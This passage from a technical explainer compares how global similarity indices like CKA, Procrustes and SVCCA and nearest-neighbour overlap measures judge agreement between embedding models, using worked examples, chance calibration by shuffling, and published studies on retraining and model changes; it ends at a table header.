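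Neighbour overlap, which some papers call "mutual k-nearest neighbours", and Jaccard similarity depend only on which cases are in each neighbour set, not on their order or distances. Every swap at the boundary therefore counts in full, however small the difference in distance between the swapped cases.

A rank-based score gives more weight to the closest neighbours. Klabunde and colleagues describe one by Wang and colleagues that works only with the shared neighbours. If a shared neighbour has rank r in one network and r′ in the other, it contributes

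2 / ((1 + |r − r′|)(r + r′)).

The score is the sum of these contributions divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, where K is the number of shared neighbours. At k = 3, A and B share only the leaking roof, which ranks first in both, so the score is the maximum of 1 even though two of the three neighbours differ. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply it by the Jaccard similarity to get a rank-weighted overlap, which is 0.20 here. This product falls when neighbours swap places within the set or across its boundary, even if they are almost equally close.

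Second-order cosine compares similarities instead. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) introduced this version in *Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?* to track changes in word meaning. The calculation has three steps.

1. Take the union of the case's two neighbour sets.
2. For each network, list the case's cosine similarity to every member of the union.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists.

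Hamilton and colleagues compared a neighbour-based measure of how much a word had changed with the distance its vector moved once they had aligned the vectors from different decades. The word "cell", whose use shifted from prisons to telephones, changed more by the neighbour-based measure, while "promise" changed more by vector distance.

For the tenant's case at k = 3, the union contains all five disputes. Subtracting the distances from 1 gives the two lists:

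- A: 0.690, 0.682, 0.679, 0.677, 0.674
- B: 0.688, 0.673, 0.678, 0.681, 0.683

Their cosine similarity is 0.99996.

| Score at k = 3 | Value | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.33 | Order within the set, sizes of distances |
| Jaccard | 0.20 | Order within the set, sizes of distances |
| Rank-weighted overlap | 0.20 | Sizes of distances |
| Second-order cosine | 0.99996 | Swaps between almost equally close cases |

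The second-order cosine is so high because the swapped neighbours are almost equally close in both networks, but it can stay high even when they are not. If B instead gave the roof, lift and plumber a similarity of 0.75 and the other two disputes 0.55, it would separate its three neighbours clearly from the rest, yet its second-order cosine with A would still be 0.99. Both lists consist of fairly large positive numbers, so they point in nearly the same direction even when individual values differ.

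The same combination appears in node embeddings, which assign a vector to each node in a network, such as each paper in a citation network. Schumacher, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Randomness on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, found second-order cosines of 0.98 or more for three methods whose Jaccard similarities rarely exceeded 0.7. They suggest that the methods form tight clusters, in which small changes in angle can replace all of a node's nearest neighbours. Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026), in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, found a similar gap between the two scores for most of the methods they tested.

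### Are the swaps only ties?

One could object that low overlap exaggerates the disagreement. If mould is at 0.321 and the lift at 0.323, the choice between them is nearly arbitrary in either network, yet the overlap score counts a lost neighbour when they swap places. On this view, the second-order cosine of 0.99996 describes A and B better.

The objection is right about near-duplicates, which are interchangeable for most purposes. But two cases can be equally far from a third without being close to each other. If they lie at the same Euclidean distance from the third in perpendicular directions, they are 1.41 times as far from each other as from it. In A, the lost-job and plumber disputes are almost equally close to the heating dispute, but they resemble it for different reasons. In the first section's audit, the model gave them different verdicts, and exchanging them changed the report.

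A tie in one network may also be a clear preference in the other. To tell whether it is, an analyst needs to know how far down the replaced neighbour ranks in the other network. In B, the lost-job dispute ranks fifth, 0.008 beyond the last member of the set at k = 3. If it had dropped to 400th place, narrow margins in A would not explain the change.

The analyst also needs to know how much the distances vary for reasons unrelated to the switch from A to B. Retraining each network with several seeds would show this. If the analyst can't retrain a model, as with a commercial embedding model, they can instead reword the cases without changing their meaning, but this tests only sensitivity to wording, not to training.

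The lost-job dispute's distance from the heating case minus the plumber dispute's is −0.008 in A, where the lost job is closer, and +0.010 in B, where the plumber is closer. Runs with different seeds can show whether the networks disagree about the order. If the sign of the difference changes from seed to seed within each network, the two disputes are effectively tied. If it stays negative in A's runs and positive in B's, the networks disagree, however small the gap.

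## How a high global score and different neighbours occur together

Two networks can sort cases into the same broad groups but arrange the cases within each group in unrelated ways. A global index then mostly measures the similarity in grouping, so it can be high. Neighbour overlap can still be low, because a case's nearest neighbours usually come from its own group, where the two arrangements differ.

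### Ten topics

Suppose the pool contains 1,000 disputes, 100 in each of ten topics such as housing, shopping and wages. Each network represents a dispute with 110 numbers. Ten of them give the centre of the dispute's topic, which lies at distance 1 from the origin on its own axis and is the same in both networks. The other 100 give the dispute's position relative to that centre. They are random draws from a normal distribution with variance 0.005, so their variances add up to 0.5. B's draws are independent of A's, so the networks have nothing in common within a topic.

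The topics are far enough apart that they do not mix. The squared distance between two disputes in the same topic averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.14. For two disputes in different topics, the distance between the topic centres adds 2, so the average is 3. In a pool of this size, the farthest pair within a topic would typically have a squared distance of about 1.7, and the closest pair from different topics about 2.5. So in both networks, a dispute's ten nearest neighbours all come from the 99 others in its topic.

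To compute CKA, we need the variance along each direction. Centring removes one of the ten directions that separate the topics and leaves nine, each with variance 0.1. The 100 directions within topics have variance 0.005 each. Only the nine are shared, and CKA weights each direction by its squared variance, so

CKA = 9 × 0.1² / (9 × 0.1² + 100 × 0.005²) = 0.09/0.0925 ≈ 0.97.

This calculation treats the two sets of random draws as exactly uncorrelated. In a sample of 1,000, they would be slightly correlated by chance, but this would change CKA by less than 0.001.

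B's draws are independent of A's, so at k = 10, B's neighbours for a dispute are in effect ten picked at random from the 99 in the right topic. Each of A's ten neighbours has a 10 in 99 chance of being among them, so the expected overlap is 10/99, or about 0.10. About a third of the disputes have no neighbours in common across the two networks.

A case that is among A's ten nearest neighbours but not B's is equally likely to have any rank from 11th to 99th in B. Its average rank is 55th, so the differences are not just swaps between almost equally close cases. For the tenant with the broken heating, both networks would return ten housing disputes, but typically only one would appear on both lists. The CKA of 0.97 alone would give an auditor no reason to expect so little overlap.

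### The same networks under the other indices

Procrustes similarity and SVCCA give quite different scores for this pair. The table shows approximate values for the pool of 1,000 and for a pool so large that accidental correlations disappear.

| Index | 1,000 cases | Very large pool |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| SVCCA, 60% cut | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA, 99% cut | 0.33 | 0.08 |

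Procrustes similarity counts variance without squaring it. The shared directions hold 0.9 out of a total variance of 1.4, which gives a score of 0.64. With only 1,000 cases and 100 unrelated directions, the best rotation also aligns some chance similarities between the two sets of random draws, which raises the score to about 0.74.

The SVCCA score depends almost entirely on how much of the variance is kept. The nine shared directions hold 64 per cent of the variance, so a 60 per cent threshold keeps exactly those nine and the score is almost 1. The usual 99 per cent threshold also keeps nearly all of the 100 unrelated directions, which outnumber the shared ones by about ten to one and lower the score. With only 1,000 cases, accidental correlations again raise it.

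Although Procrustes similarity and SVCCA with a 99 per cent cut give lower scores in this example, neither is a good substitute for measuring neighbour overlap. If we shrink every topic until its total internal variance is 0.005 instead of 0.5, Procrustes similarity rises above 0.99, because almost all the variance now lies between topics. SVCCA also rises to almost 1, because the 99 per cent cut removes the directions within topics. The overlap is still 0.10, since shrinking a topic does not change the order of the distances within it.

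### Why a small disagreement has such different effects

Now suppose the arrangement within topics is partly the same in both networks. Let each of the 100 internal coordinates in A have the same correlation with its counterpart in B.

| Correlation within topics | CKA | Overlap at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.973 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

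The three middle overlaps are approximations that treat the squared distances within a topic as normally distributed. Across the table, overlap rises from 0.10 to 1, while CKA rises only from 0.97 to 1. When the correlation rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the gap between CKA and 1 shrinks by a factor of about ten, but the gap between overlap and 1 shrinks by a factor of only about three.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a general explanation. They set out to reconcile four studies that had reached conflicting conclusions about whether large networks are converging on a common representation, partly because the studies used different scores. To analyse CKA, they split B's squared distances into two parts. One part is an increasing function of A's squared distances, which stretches the map without changing the order of near and far. The other is a residual, which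 is whatever the function can't account for. If the residual is small, its effect on CKA is to lower it by about

σ²/(2ς²).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the residual, and ς is the global spread of the stretched distances, roughly the typical size of an entry in their table after centring. A residual one-tenth as large as the global spread lowers CKA by 0.005, and halving the residual cuts this shortfall to a quarter. The proof assumes many cases and residuals that are independent from pair to pair. The ten topics do not meet the second assumption, because all pairs that include the same dispute share its random draws, but CKA's shortfall in the table is still proportional to the square of the residual.

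In *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) consider vectors of length 1 and a version of CKA without centring. They show that, when the two tables of dot products have the same overall size, the score falls short of 1 in proportion to the squared difference between the two networks' squared distances, averaged over all pairs of cases. With 1,000 cases and k = 10, only 10 of the 999 distances from each case are to its nearest neighbours, so about 99 per cent of the terms in the average involve other distances.

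The number of neighbours that change between networks depends on how many cases cross the boundary of the neighbour set. For any case and any cut-off distance in B, some of the case's neighbours in A may lie beyond the cut-off, and some cases that are not its neighbours in A may lie within it. Shi and colleagues prove that the number of neighbours replaced in B always lies between the sizes of these two groups. They also derive the expected number of replacements, up to a stated error, from how distances near the boundary vary between the networks.

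How many cases cross depends on how crowded the boundary is. By the formula in the previous section, cases near the boundary are about r/(kD) apart, where r is the distance to the k-th neighbour and D is the number of directions in which nearby cases vary. If the residual has an average size of a, roughly kDa/(2r) neighbours get replaced. Dividing by k gives the share replaced:

1 − overlap ≈ Da/(2r).

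Shi and colleagues derive this formula by a heuristic argument, and it holds only while the share of neighbours that change is small. With D = 20 and a residual of 1 per cent of the neighbour distance, about 10 per cent of neighbours change, and halving the residual halves that share. By contrast, a residual of 1 per cent of the global spread lowers CKA by about 0.00005.

The effect on CKA depends on the square of the residual relative to the spread of the whole map, while the effect on neighbours is proportional to the residual itself and depends on the distances near the neighbourhood boundary. In clustered data, those distances can be much smaller than the global spread, which makes the difference between the two effects even larger.

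### Exact and approximate agreement

Shi and colleagues order the kinds of exact agreement so that each implies the next. If two networks have the same distances up to a common factor, they order all distances in the pool the same way. They then also rank the other cases by distance from each case in the same way, and so have the same neighbour sets. None of these implications holds in reverse. For example, two networks can share every neighbour set and still rank more distant cases differently.

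CKA depends on information near the top of the chain, so it is the stricter test when agreement is exact. Shi and colleagues point out that it may not be stricter once a test allows some tolerance. Two networks can pass a loose test of their distances but fail a strict test of their neighbours because two points are nearly tied for the last place among the nearest neighbours.

When the shrunken topics have a total internal variance of 0.005, CKA is about 0.999997 and the overlap is 0.10. Shrinking the topics further brings both CKA and Procrustes similarity as close to 1 as we like without changing the overlap. No threshold below 1 on either index can therefore guarantee shared neighbours for every possible pair of networks. If the internal variance reaches zero, both indices equal 1, but all the disputes in a topic are then at the same point, so their order is tied.

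A guarantee for a single case must use that case's own distances, as the margin condition does, but such guarantees are often too cautious to be useful. Shi and colleagues derived one for networks that differ by unequal stretching. It guarantees a case's k nearest neighbours if the ratio of its squared distances to the (k + 1)-th and k-th neighbours exceeds a measure of how unequal the stretching is. They tested it on image networks trained on CIFAR-5m, a large set of small synthetic photographs. At k = 10, the guarantee covered at most 4.7 per cent of the cases. Yet with 250,000 training images and weight decay, a common method for keeping a network's weights small, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours within a tolerance set in advance. The lack of a guarantee therefore does not show that neighbours will change.

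### What average alignment guarantees for one case

An auditor may also want to know how close each case lies to its counterpart after the Procrustes rotation. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, prove a bound on the average. Suppose that the dot products of pairs of cases differ between the networks by δ, as a root-mean-square average over all pairs. Then the best rotation leaves an average squared distance of at most

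√(2D) × δ

between each case's two positions, where D is the number of columns. The bound does not depend on the number of cases and does not require centring. It is also tight, in that Maystre and colleagues give an example that reaches it.

For the original ten topics, δ is about 0.07 and D is 110, so the bound is about 1.05. The actual average after the best rotation is about 0.73, which is well below the squared distance of 3 between disputes in different topics but not far below the distance of 1 between disputes in the same topic. A typical dispute is therefore still close to the right topic after the rotation, but its position within the topic is mostly lost.

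The bound is less informative for a single case, because a small average can hide a large individual movement. Suppose that the vectors for 1,000 cases have length 1 and an average squared displacement of 0.001. Every vector may have moved slightly, or 999 may have stayed where they were while one moved by a squared distance of 1, which is a turn of 60 degrees. The case whose vector turned could lose all its neighbours.

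The bound can guarantee every case's neighbours only if agreement is extremely close. The previous section showed that a case with a margin of 0.002 in Euclidean distance keeps its neighbours if every case moves by less than 0.0005. To rule out any one of 1,000 cases moving that far, the average squared displacement would have to be below 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. With 3,072 columns, δ would then have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹² or less, far below the rounding error of single-precision numbers.

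Rotating one network's vectors cannot make two networks agree on neighbours, because rotation leaves the distances within each network unchanged. Maystre and colleagues recommend rotation so that one system can use vectors from two networks together. For example, a search engine could compare query vectors from a new network with stored document vectors from an old one.

### Low CKA with the same neighbours

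The opposite combination is also possible. CKA can be low even though every neighbour set is the same, for instance if one network stretches the distances by an increasing function. Shi and colleagues study the function

new squared distance = 2 − 2e^(−βd/2),

where d is the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 and β controls the strength of the stretching. Suppose we scale the vectors in the ten-topic example to length 1. Squared distances within a topic are then about 0.67, and those between topics are about 2. With β = 10, these become about 1.93 and 1.9999. The neighbours are the same as before, but the large difference between the two kinds of distance has almost disappeared.

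As β grows, CKA between the original and stretched maps approaches √(P/(N − 1)), where N is the number of cases and P is the effective number of directions from the previous section, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². For the ten topics, P is about 21, so CKA falls towards 0.15 while the overlap stays at 1. The stretched map can need as many as N dimensions. Shi and colleagues note that such a drop in CKA could not happen with a dense sample in a shared low-dimensional space, because the order of the distances then nearly fixes the shape of the map.

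Training could in principle produce such a stretch. Shi and colleagues compared two loss functions, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss, in an idealised model of contrastive learning, in which a network learns to place matched inputs close together. As the training data grow, learners using the two losses come to agree on the order of all distances, while their CKA settles below 1. In simulations, none of 96 pairs of learners agreed exactly on the order of the distances among eight test inputs with up to 2²⁸ training examples, but 94 of 96 did with 2³⁴. Image networks trained on CIFAR-5m did not match the prediction, since those trained with the two losses disagreed even about neighbours.

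Stretching also explains little of the difference between existing vision and language networks. For 136 pairs, Shi and colleagues fitted a straight line between the two networks' squared distances, then an arbitrary increasing curve. At the median, the curve explained at most about 0.1 per cent more of the discrepancy. Most of what the straight line left unexplained remained after the curve was fitted, and this remainder can change neighbours.

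Moving a whole group of cases is another way to lower CKA. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a representation with a copy of itself in which some cases had moved a distance c in one direction. As c grows, CKA approaches

(ρ/(1 − ρ)) × (‖m‖²/s) × √P,

where ρ is the share of cases that did not move, m is the mean position of those cases, s is the average squared length of all cases, and P is again the effective number of directions. All of these come from the original, centred representation. If we move one of the ten topics far away from the others, the formula gives a CKA of about 0.33. No dispute loses a neighbour, because the distances within every topic are the same as before.

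A single case can produce an even lower score. If one typical dispute moves far from the other 999, CKA falls towards about 0.005. Its own neighbours may all change, and it drops out of the neighbour sets that included it, ten on average, but the overlap across the pool is still about 0.998. Such an outlier could be a blank document or a file in the wrong format, so a very low CKA may be a reason to look for outliers before concluding that the networks differ.

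Davari and colleagues tested the effect on two sets of 10,000 random points, each filling a cube in 1,000 dimensions. The cubes' centres were 1.1 apart, and moving one cube soon brought CKA below 0.2. They say the move preserves local geometry, which is true within each cube but not for neighbours among all the points. The squared distance between two points in the same cube averages about 167, with a standard deviation of about 6, and the average for points in different cubes is only 1.2 higher. Many points therefore had neighbours in the other cube before the move, and a large enough move would separate them. Moving a whole group preserves neighbours only if the groups were already well separated, as the ten topics are.

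In a more realistic test, Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of an image network trained on CIFAR-10 and shifted the representations of all images in one class in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA between the original and shifted versions fell almost to 0, although the same linear classifier could still classify both with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Shifting the representation of a single image had a similar effect, but only at a much larger distance.

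Outliers can also raise CKA. If two networks both put the same small group far from everything else, the direction separating that group from the rest dominates both representations, and CKA approaches 1 however the remaining cases are arranged. Davari and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a network to increase the CKA between all its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy fell only from 85.9 to 85.5 per cent. Their plot of the last hidden layer showed that the network had moved part of one class far away from the other images.

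Changes that scramble nearest neighbours can also lower CKA, so a low CKA is not evidence that the neighbours are intact. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong, irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can lower their CKA. Noise that strong would also change which cases are nearest.

Two maps can also differ as a whole even when their neighbour overlap is perfect. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) gives an example with three tight clusters, in which the third moves from near the first to near the second. If k is one less than the cluster size, every case keeps all its neighbours and the overlap stays at 1. A larger k would reveal the change, because the extra neighbours of the cases in the third cluster would come from the second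 cluster instead of the first.

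## Chance levels and the size of the pool

Two unrelated networks score above 0 on both CKA and neighbour overlap because some agreement arises by chance. For CKA, this chance agreement grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of cases, while for overlap it depends only on k and the size of the pool. A CKA of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.5 can therefore mean very different things, so an auditor learns little from comparing the raw values.

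### What unrelated networks score

If networks A and B have nothing in common, each of A's k neighbours for a case has a k/(N − 1) chance of being among B's. The expected overlap, as a fraction of k, is therefore also k/(N − 1), however many columns the networks have. The expected Jaccard similarity is about half as large when k is a small share of the pool.

The CKA formula includes the squared correlation of every pair of components, and for unrelated components this averages 1/(N − 1). That is tiny for one pair, but two networks with 768 components each have about 590,000 pairs. Putting 1/(N − 1) into the formula for every pair gives the chance level:

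chance CKA = √(P_A P_B)/(N − 1)

Here P_A and P_B are the effective numbers of directions in the two representations, calculated from the sample. If all D columns vary independently and equally, the chance level is about D/(D + N − 1), the formula on the project page for *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. When the number of cases, N, is much larger than D, this is close to D/N.

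| Size of audit | Chance CKA, 768 columns | Chance CKA, 3,072 columns | Chance overlap, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cases | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 cases | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 cases | 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |

In the smallest audit with 3,072 columns, a CKA of 0.95 would be barely better than chance, while an overlap of 0.50 would be ten times the chance level. In the largest audit, both chance levels are small enough to ignore.

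Real embeddings usually have a few directions with much more variance than the rest, which makes P smaller than the number of columns and lowers the chance level. The ten-topic networks of the previous section have 110 columns but a P of about 21, so with 1,000 cases their chance CKA is 0.02. An auditor has to estimate the chance level from the data rather than from the number of columns.

Accidental agreement also raises the CKA of networks that really agree. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* works through an example in which each column of A has the same correlation with its counterpart in B. If that correlation is 0.5, CKA would be 0.25 in an unlimited sample. With 1,000 cases and 3,072 columns, it would be about 0.816, compared with 0.755 for unrelated networks. As more columns are added, the score approaches 1, whatever the true correlation.

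### Calibration by shuffling

The same paper proposes a correction that works for any similarity score. It compares the score with the scores the same two representations get when their rows no longer correspond.

1. Compute the score with the rows correctly paired.
2. Put B's rows in random order and compute the score again. A's row for the tenant with the broken heating now sits opposite B's row for some other dispute. Each map keeps all its distances, and only the pairing between the maps is lost. Repeat this at least 200 times.
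3. Combine the original score with the shuffled scores and find the 95th percentile, τ. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st of the 201 scores in ascending order.
4. Rescale the original score so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1. A score below τ counts as 0.

The fourth step is

calibrated score = (score − τ)/(1 − τ).

The division matters because chance agreement uses up part of the scale. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the score is only 0.061 above chance, but only 0.245 of the scale lies above chance. Dividing one by the other gives 0.25, the value that an unlimited sample would have given. (τ is slightly higher than the average shuffled score, but with so many columns the shuffled scores hardly vary.)

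If the cases are interchangeable, unrelated networks get a calibrated score above 0 at most 5 per cent of the time. For CKA, the calibrated values in the paper's simulations closely matched those from an algebraic correction that Murphy and colleagues published in 2024. No such formula existed for neighbour overlap. The shuffling also takes little compute, because it doesn't change either network's neighbour sets, so the auditor finds them only once. On one consumer graphics card, 200 shuffles took 52 milliseconds for overlap and 20 for linear CKA.

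Calibration can't fix a comparison when τ is close to 1, because the chance level is then almost as high as the score for a perfect match. In that case, the project page for *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends adding cases, reducing the number of dimensions or choosing another measure.

When researchers compare every layer of network A with every layer of network B and report the highest score, trying more pairs raises the best accidental match, so deeper networks look more alike. To correct for this, they apply each shuffle to all of B's layers at once, find the highest score again, and calibrate the original highest score against those from the shuffles. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result leaves some of the inflation.

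### The image–text test

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* used this method to re-examine a claim that Huh and colleagues made in 2024. They argued that as networks grow, those trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, converge on a common representation of the world.

The test used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions, counting each image and its caption as one case. Vision models processed the images and language models processed the captions. For each of 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, the paper took the highest score over all pairs of layers. It calculated how strongly that score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

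| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw scores | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes row covers only 48 pairs, all with vision models from the DINOv2 family, because recalculating that index for each shuffle takes a lot of computation.

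The correlation for CKA fell because larger language models tend to be both wider and more capable. The networks in the test had between 0.19 and 8 columns per case, so the chance level for CKA varied greatly between pairs and rose with model size. For overlap at k = 10, the chance level was 10/1,023, or about 0.01, for every pair of layers. Calibration therefore subtracted a similar small amount from every overlap and could hardly change the correlation.

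Agreement about neighbours remains after the correction, while the global trend largely disappears. This is compatible with the previous section, where networks had a high CKA but few neighbours in common, because a correlation with capability only shows whether scores rise from weaker to stronger models. If overlap rose steadily from 0.05 to 0.15, the correlation would be high even though at least 85 per cent of neighbours differed in every pair.

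All 204 pairs agreed significantly more than chance on both the global and local measures, but there was weaker evidence that global agreement increases with capability.

The raw overlap shows whether the models shared most of their neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports it for one pair from the same test, the vision model DINOv2-base and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. At k = 10 the overlap was 0.135, which is about 14 times the chance level but means that the models shared fewer than 1.4 of their ten nearest neighbours on average. At k = 1 it was 0.058, about 60 times chance, so the models chose different nearest neighbours in 94 per cent of cases. Correcting the k = 10 figure for chance lowers it only to 0.126.

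The models can agree about neighbours far more than chance predicts, and by a wider margin as they improve, yet still disagree about most of them. An auditor who looks up ten similar cases needs the raw share of neighbours the models have in common, because the neighbours they don't share could change the auditor's report.

### Making the pool denser

In a pool of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. Two models then agree because the pool contains no other close match. With a million images, they can disagree, because a vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose while a language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

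Koepke and colleagues tested how much the size of the pool matters. They still looked up neighbours for the original 1,024 cases, but enlarged the pool to a million Wikipedia pairs and then to 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. They removed near-duplicates from the larger pools because these could have artificially raised the overlap.

| Neighbours looked up | Overlap, 1,024 pairs in the pool | Overlap, 15 million pairs |
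|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

The chance level at k = 10 fell even faster, from about 0.01 to less than 0.000001. The ratio of overlap to chance therefore rose, even though the models ended up sharing fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. In a large pool, a high ratio is almost no evidence that two lists of neighbours are similar.

When Koepke and colleagues replaced the short Wikipedia captions with machine-written descriptions of about 500 words, overlap was higher at every pool size but still fell as the pool grew.

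When k grew with the pool, at 1 per cent of its size (10,000 neighbours in a pool of a million), overlap stayed about the same. Koepke and colleagues also tried letting k vary from case to case. In each network, they measured the distance from each case to its k-th neighbour in the small pool, then counted everything within that distance as a neighbour as the pool grew. The two networks' neighbour sets could then differ in size, so they compared them using Jaccard similarity. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes, this score and CKA both stayed stable as the pool grew from 1 to 49 images per class, while overlap with a fixed k fell.

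Image and text models therefore agree on broad neighbourhoods but much less on which few cases are closest. Koepke and colleagues argue that the earlier image–text test also measured only broad agreement, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1 per cent of the pool. In the pool of a million, stronger language models no longer agreed better with DINOv2 than weaker ones at k = 10, but they did when k was 1 per cent of the pool. The earlier result is therefore "local" only in a broader sense, but it still shows that the models agreed more than chance.

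To check whether having more candidates for each neighbour set lowers the overlap between any two networks, Koepke and colleagues compared pairs of models that process the same kind of data. Overlap for these pairs fell by a factor of two at most as the pool grew, compared with about fifty for the image–text pair. At k = 1, two sizes of OpenLLaMA had an overlap between 0.59 and 0.62 in every pool up to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Replacing one text embedding model with another is closer to these same-data comparisons, although even the two OpenLLaMA models, from the same family, had different nearest neighbours about 40 per cent of the time.

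The previous section's formula may explain why similar networks lose so little agreement as the pool grows. In that formula, the share of neighbours that change is inversely proportional to the distance to the k-th neighbour. If nearby cases vary in 20 directions, making the pool a thousand times as dense divides that distance by only 1.4. If the networks disagree about distances as much as before, the share of neighbours that change would rise from, say, 10 to 14 per cent.

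As the pool grows, overlap falls much more for networks that agree only on which group each item belongs to. If the ten-topic pool grew from 1,000 to 10,000 disputes, each topic would hold 1,000 instead of 100, and the expected overlap at k = 10 would fall from 0.10 to 0.01, while CKA would stay at 0.97.

A pool can also fill up with variants of the same item. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt and added the images one at a time. The vision model's nearest neighbours were increasingly other images from the same prompt, while the language model's were still different prompts, because it had only one text for each. Overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, but CKA barely changed, staying between 0.63 and 0.66.

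An auditor therefore can't measure overlap on a sample of 1,000 cases and apply the figure to a pool of a million. Calibration does not solve this problem, because it corrects for chance in whatever pool the auditor has chosen. To save work, the auditor can instead look up neighbours for only a sample of cases, as Koepke and colleagues did, and search the full pool for each of them.

### Shuffling within groups

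A plain shuffle is also very easy to beat when the cases form groups. In the ten-topic example, the overlap of 0.10 equals the chance level within a topic of 100 disputes. But it is ten times the chance level for the full pool of 1,000, so the agreement about neighbours would be highly significant against a plain shuffle.

The plain shuffle misses this because it destroys the agreement about topics along with any agreement within them. For example, it can pair A's row for a housing dispute with B's row for a wage dispute. To test only the agreement within topics, an auditor can shuffle B's rows within each topic. The row for the tenant with the broken heating may then swap with the row for the leaking roof, but not with one for an unpaid wage.

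| Ten-topic example | Actual score | Chance, plain shuffle | Chance, shuffle within topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Overlap, k = 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

After a shuffle within topics, both calibrated scores would be about 0.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends shuffling within groups because the 5 per cent guarantee assumes that any case could be swapped with any other, which may not hold when the cases come in clusters. The restricted shuffle also fits an auditor's question more closely, because a tenant's dispute will nearly always have housing disputes as neighbours, and the audit depends on which ones they are.

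The result depends on how the auditor chooses the groups. If the groups are too broad, agreement on obvious subtopics still counts as better than chance. If each group holds only a few near-identical cases, shuffling barely changes anything and even good agreement looks like chance. Existing labels, such as the type of dispute, are a better basis for the groups than clusters in A's own map, which would build A's way of grouping the cases into the test.

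Two networks can also agree simply because the inputs resemble each other, for example when two descriptions share most of their words. In 2022, Cui and colleagues proposed using regression to remove this input similarity before computing CKA.

Two real networks usually agree on more than which group each item belongs to. Koepke and colleagues compared image and language models within single ImageNet classes, using a rank correlation between the two models' distances. With detailed captions, agreement reached 77 to 85 per cent of that between two vision models. The example with ten topics is therefore an extreme case, and an auditor has to measure how close a particular pair of networks comes to it.

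## Measured disagreement after retraining or changing the model

In a 2026 comparison of ten models on scientific articles, switching from one model to another replaced about seven in ten of an article's nearest neighbours. In a study of knowledge graphs, retraining one model with a new random seed replaced more than four in ten nearest neighbours. These figures depend on the data, the pool of candidate neighbours and the number of neighbours compared.

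### New seeds: word embeddings

Researchers first noticed the effect of seeds on neighbours in word embeddings. According to Schumacher and colleagues, Hellrich and Hahn found in 2016 that a word's nearest neighbours varied substantially between models trained with identical settings but different seeds. In 2018, Wendlandt and colleagues made the measurements described in the first section, where the word "international" kept four of its ten neighbours on average. Later researchers found that agreement about neighbours tended to rise with the number of dimensions, and often levelled off at around 300.

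These older results do not carry over to embeddings of whole documents.

### New seeds: node embeddings

In 2026, Schumacher and colleagues ran a much larger study, using node embeddings. They applied five embedding methods to seven graphs, which ranged in size from 2,405 linked Wikipedia pages to 51,820 co-authors, and used eleven embedding sizes from 4 to 4,096 dimensions. For nearly every combination, they trained 30 times with identical settings and compared all 435 pairs of runs.

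They measured global similarity with aligned cosine similarity and distance correlation, not CKA. Aligned cosine similarity applies the Procrustes rotation and then averages the cosine similarity between each node's two vectors. Distance correlation compares two centred tables of pairwise similarities with the same formula as CKA, then takes the square root, which makes the scores look higher. If the tables held dot products, a distance correlation of 0.9 would correspond to a CKA of 0.81.

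One of the five methods, node2vec, learns from random walks through the network. Its global scores were generally high for every number of dimensions tested and often close to 1 for the larger numbers. Its Jaccard similarity also rose with the number of dimensions and levelled off at a fairly high value. But Jaccard similarity was hardly ever close to 1 for any of the methods, although all 30 runs used the same data and settings.

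As the number of dimensions grew from 4 towards the middle of the range, the global scores of ASNE and VERSE usually fell, while the Jaccard similarity of their nearest neighbours usually rose. VERSE tended to have its highest global scores at the smallest sizes. Choosing the size of a VERSE embedding by its global stability would therefore tend to favour one whose neighbours were less stable than those of a medium-sized embedding.

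Schumacher and colleagues published most of these results as curves, but an appendix gives numbers for two methods on the Wikipedia network. They originally chose each method's training settings at 128 dimensions and used them at every embedding size. For the appendix, they chose the settings again at each size and trained ten more embeddings wherever the choice had changed. The table's last column shows how often a simple classifier, given only the embedding, put a page in the correct one of 17 classes.

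| Method and dimensions | Settings | Aligned cosine | Jaccard | Possible overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
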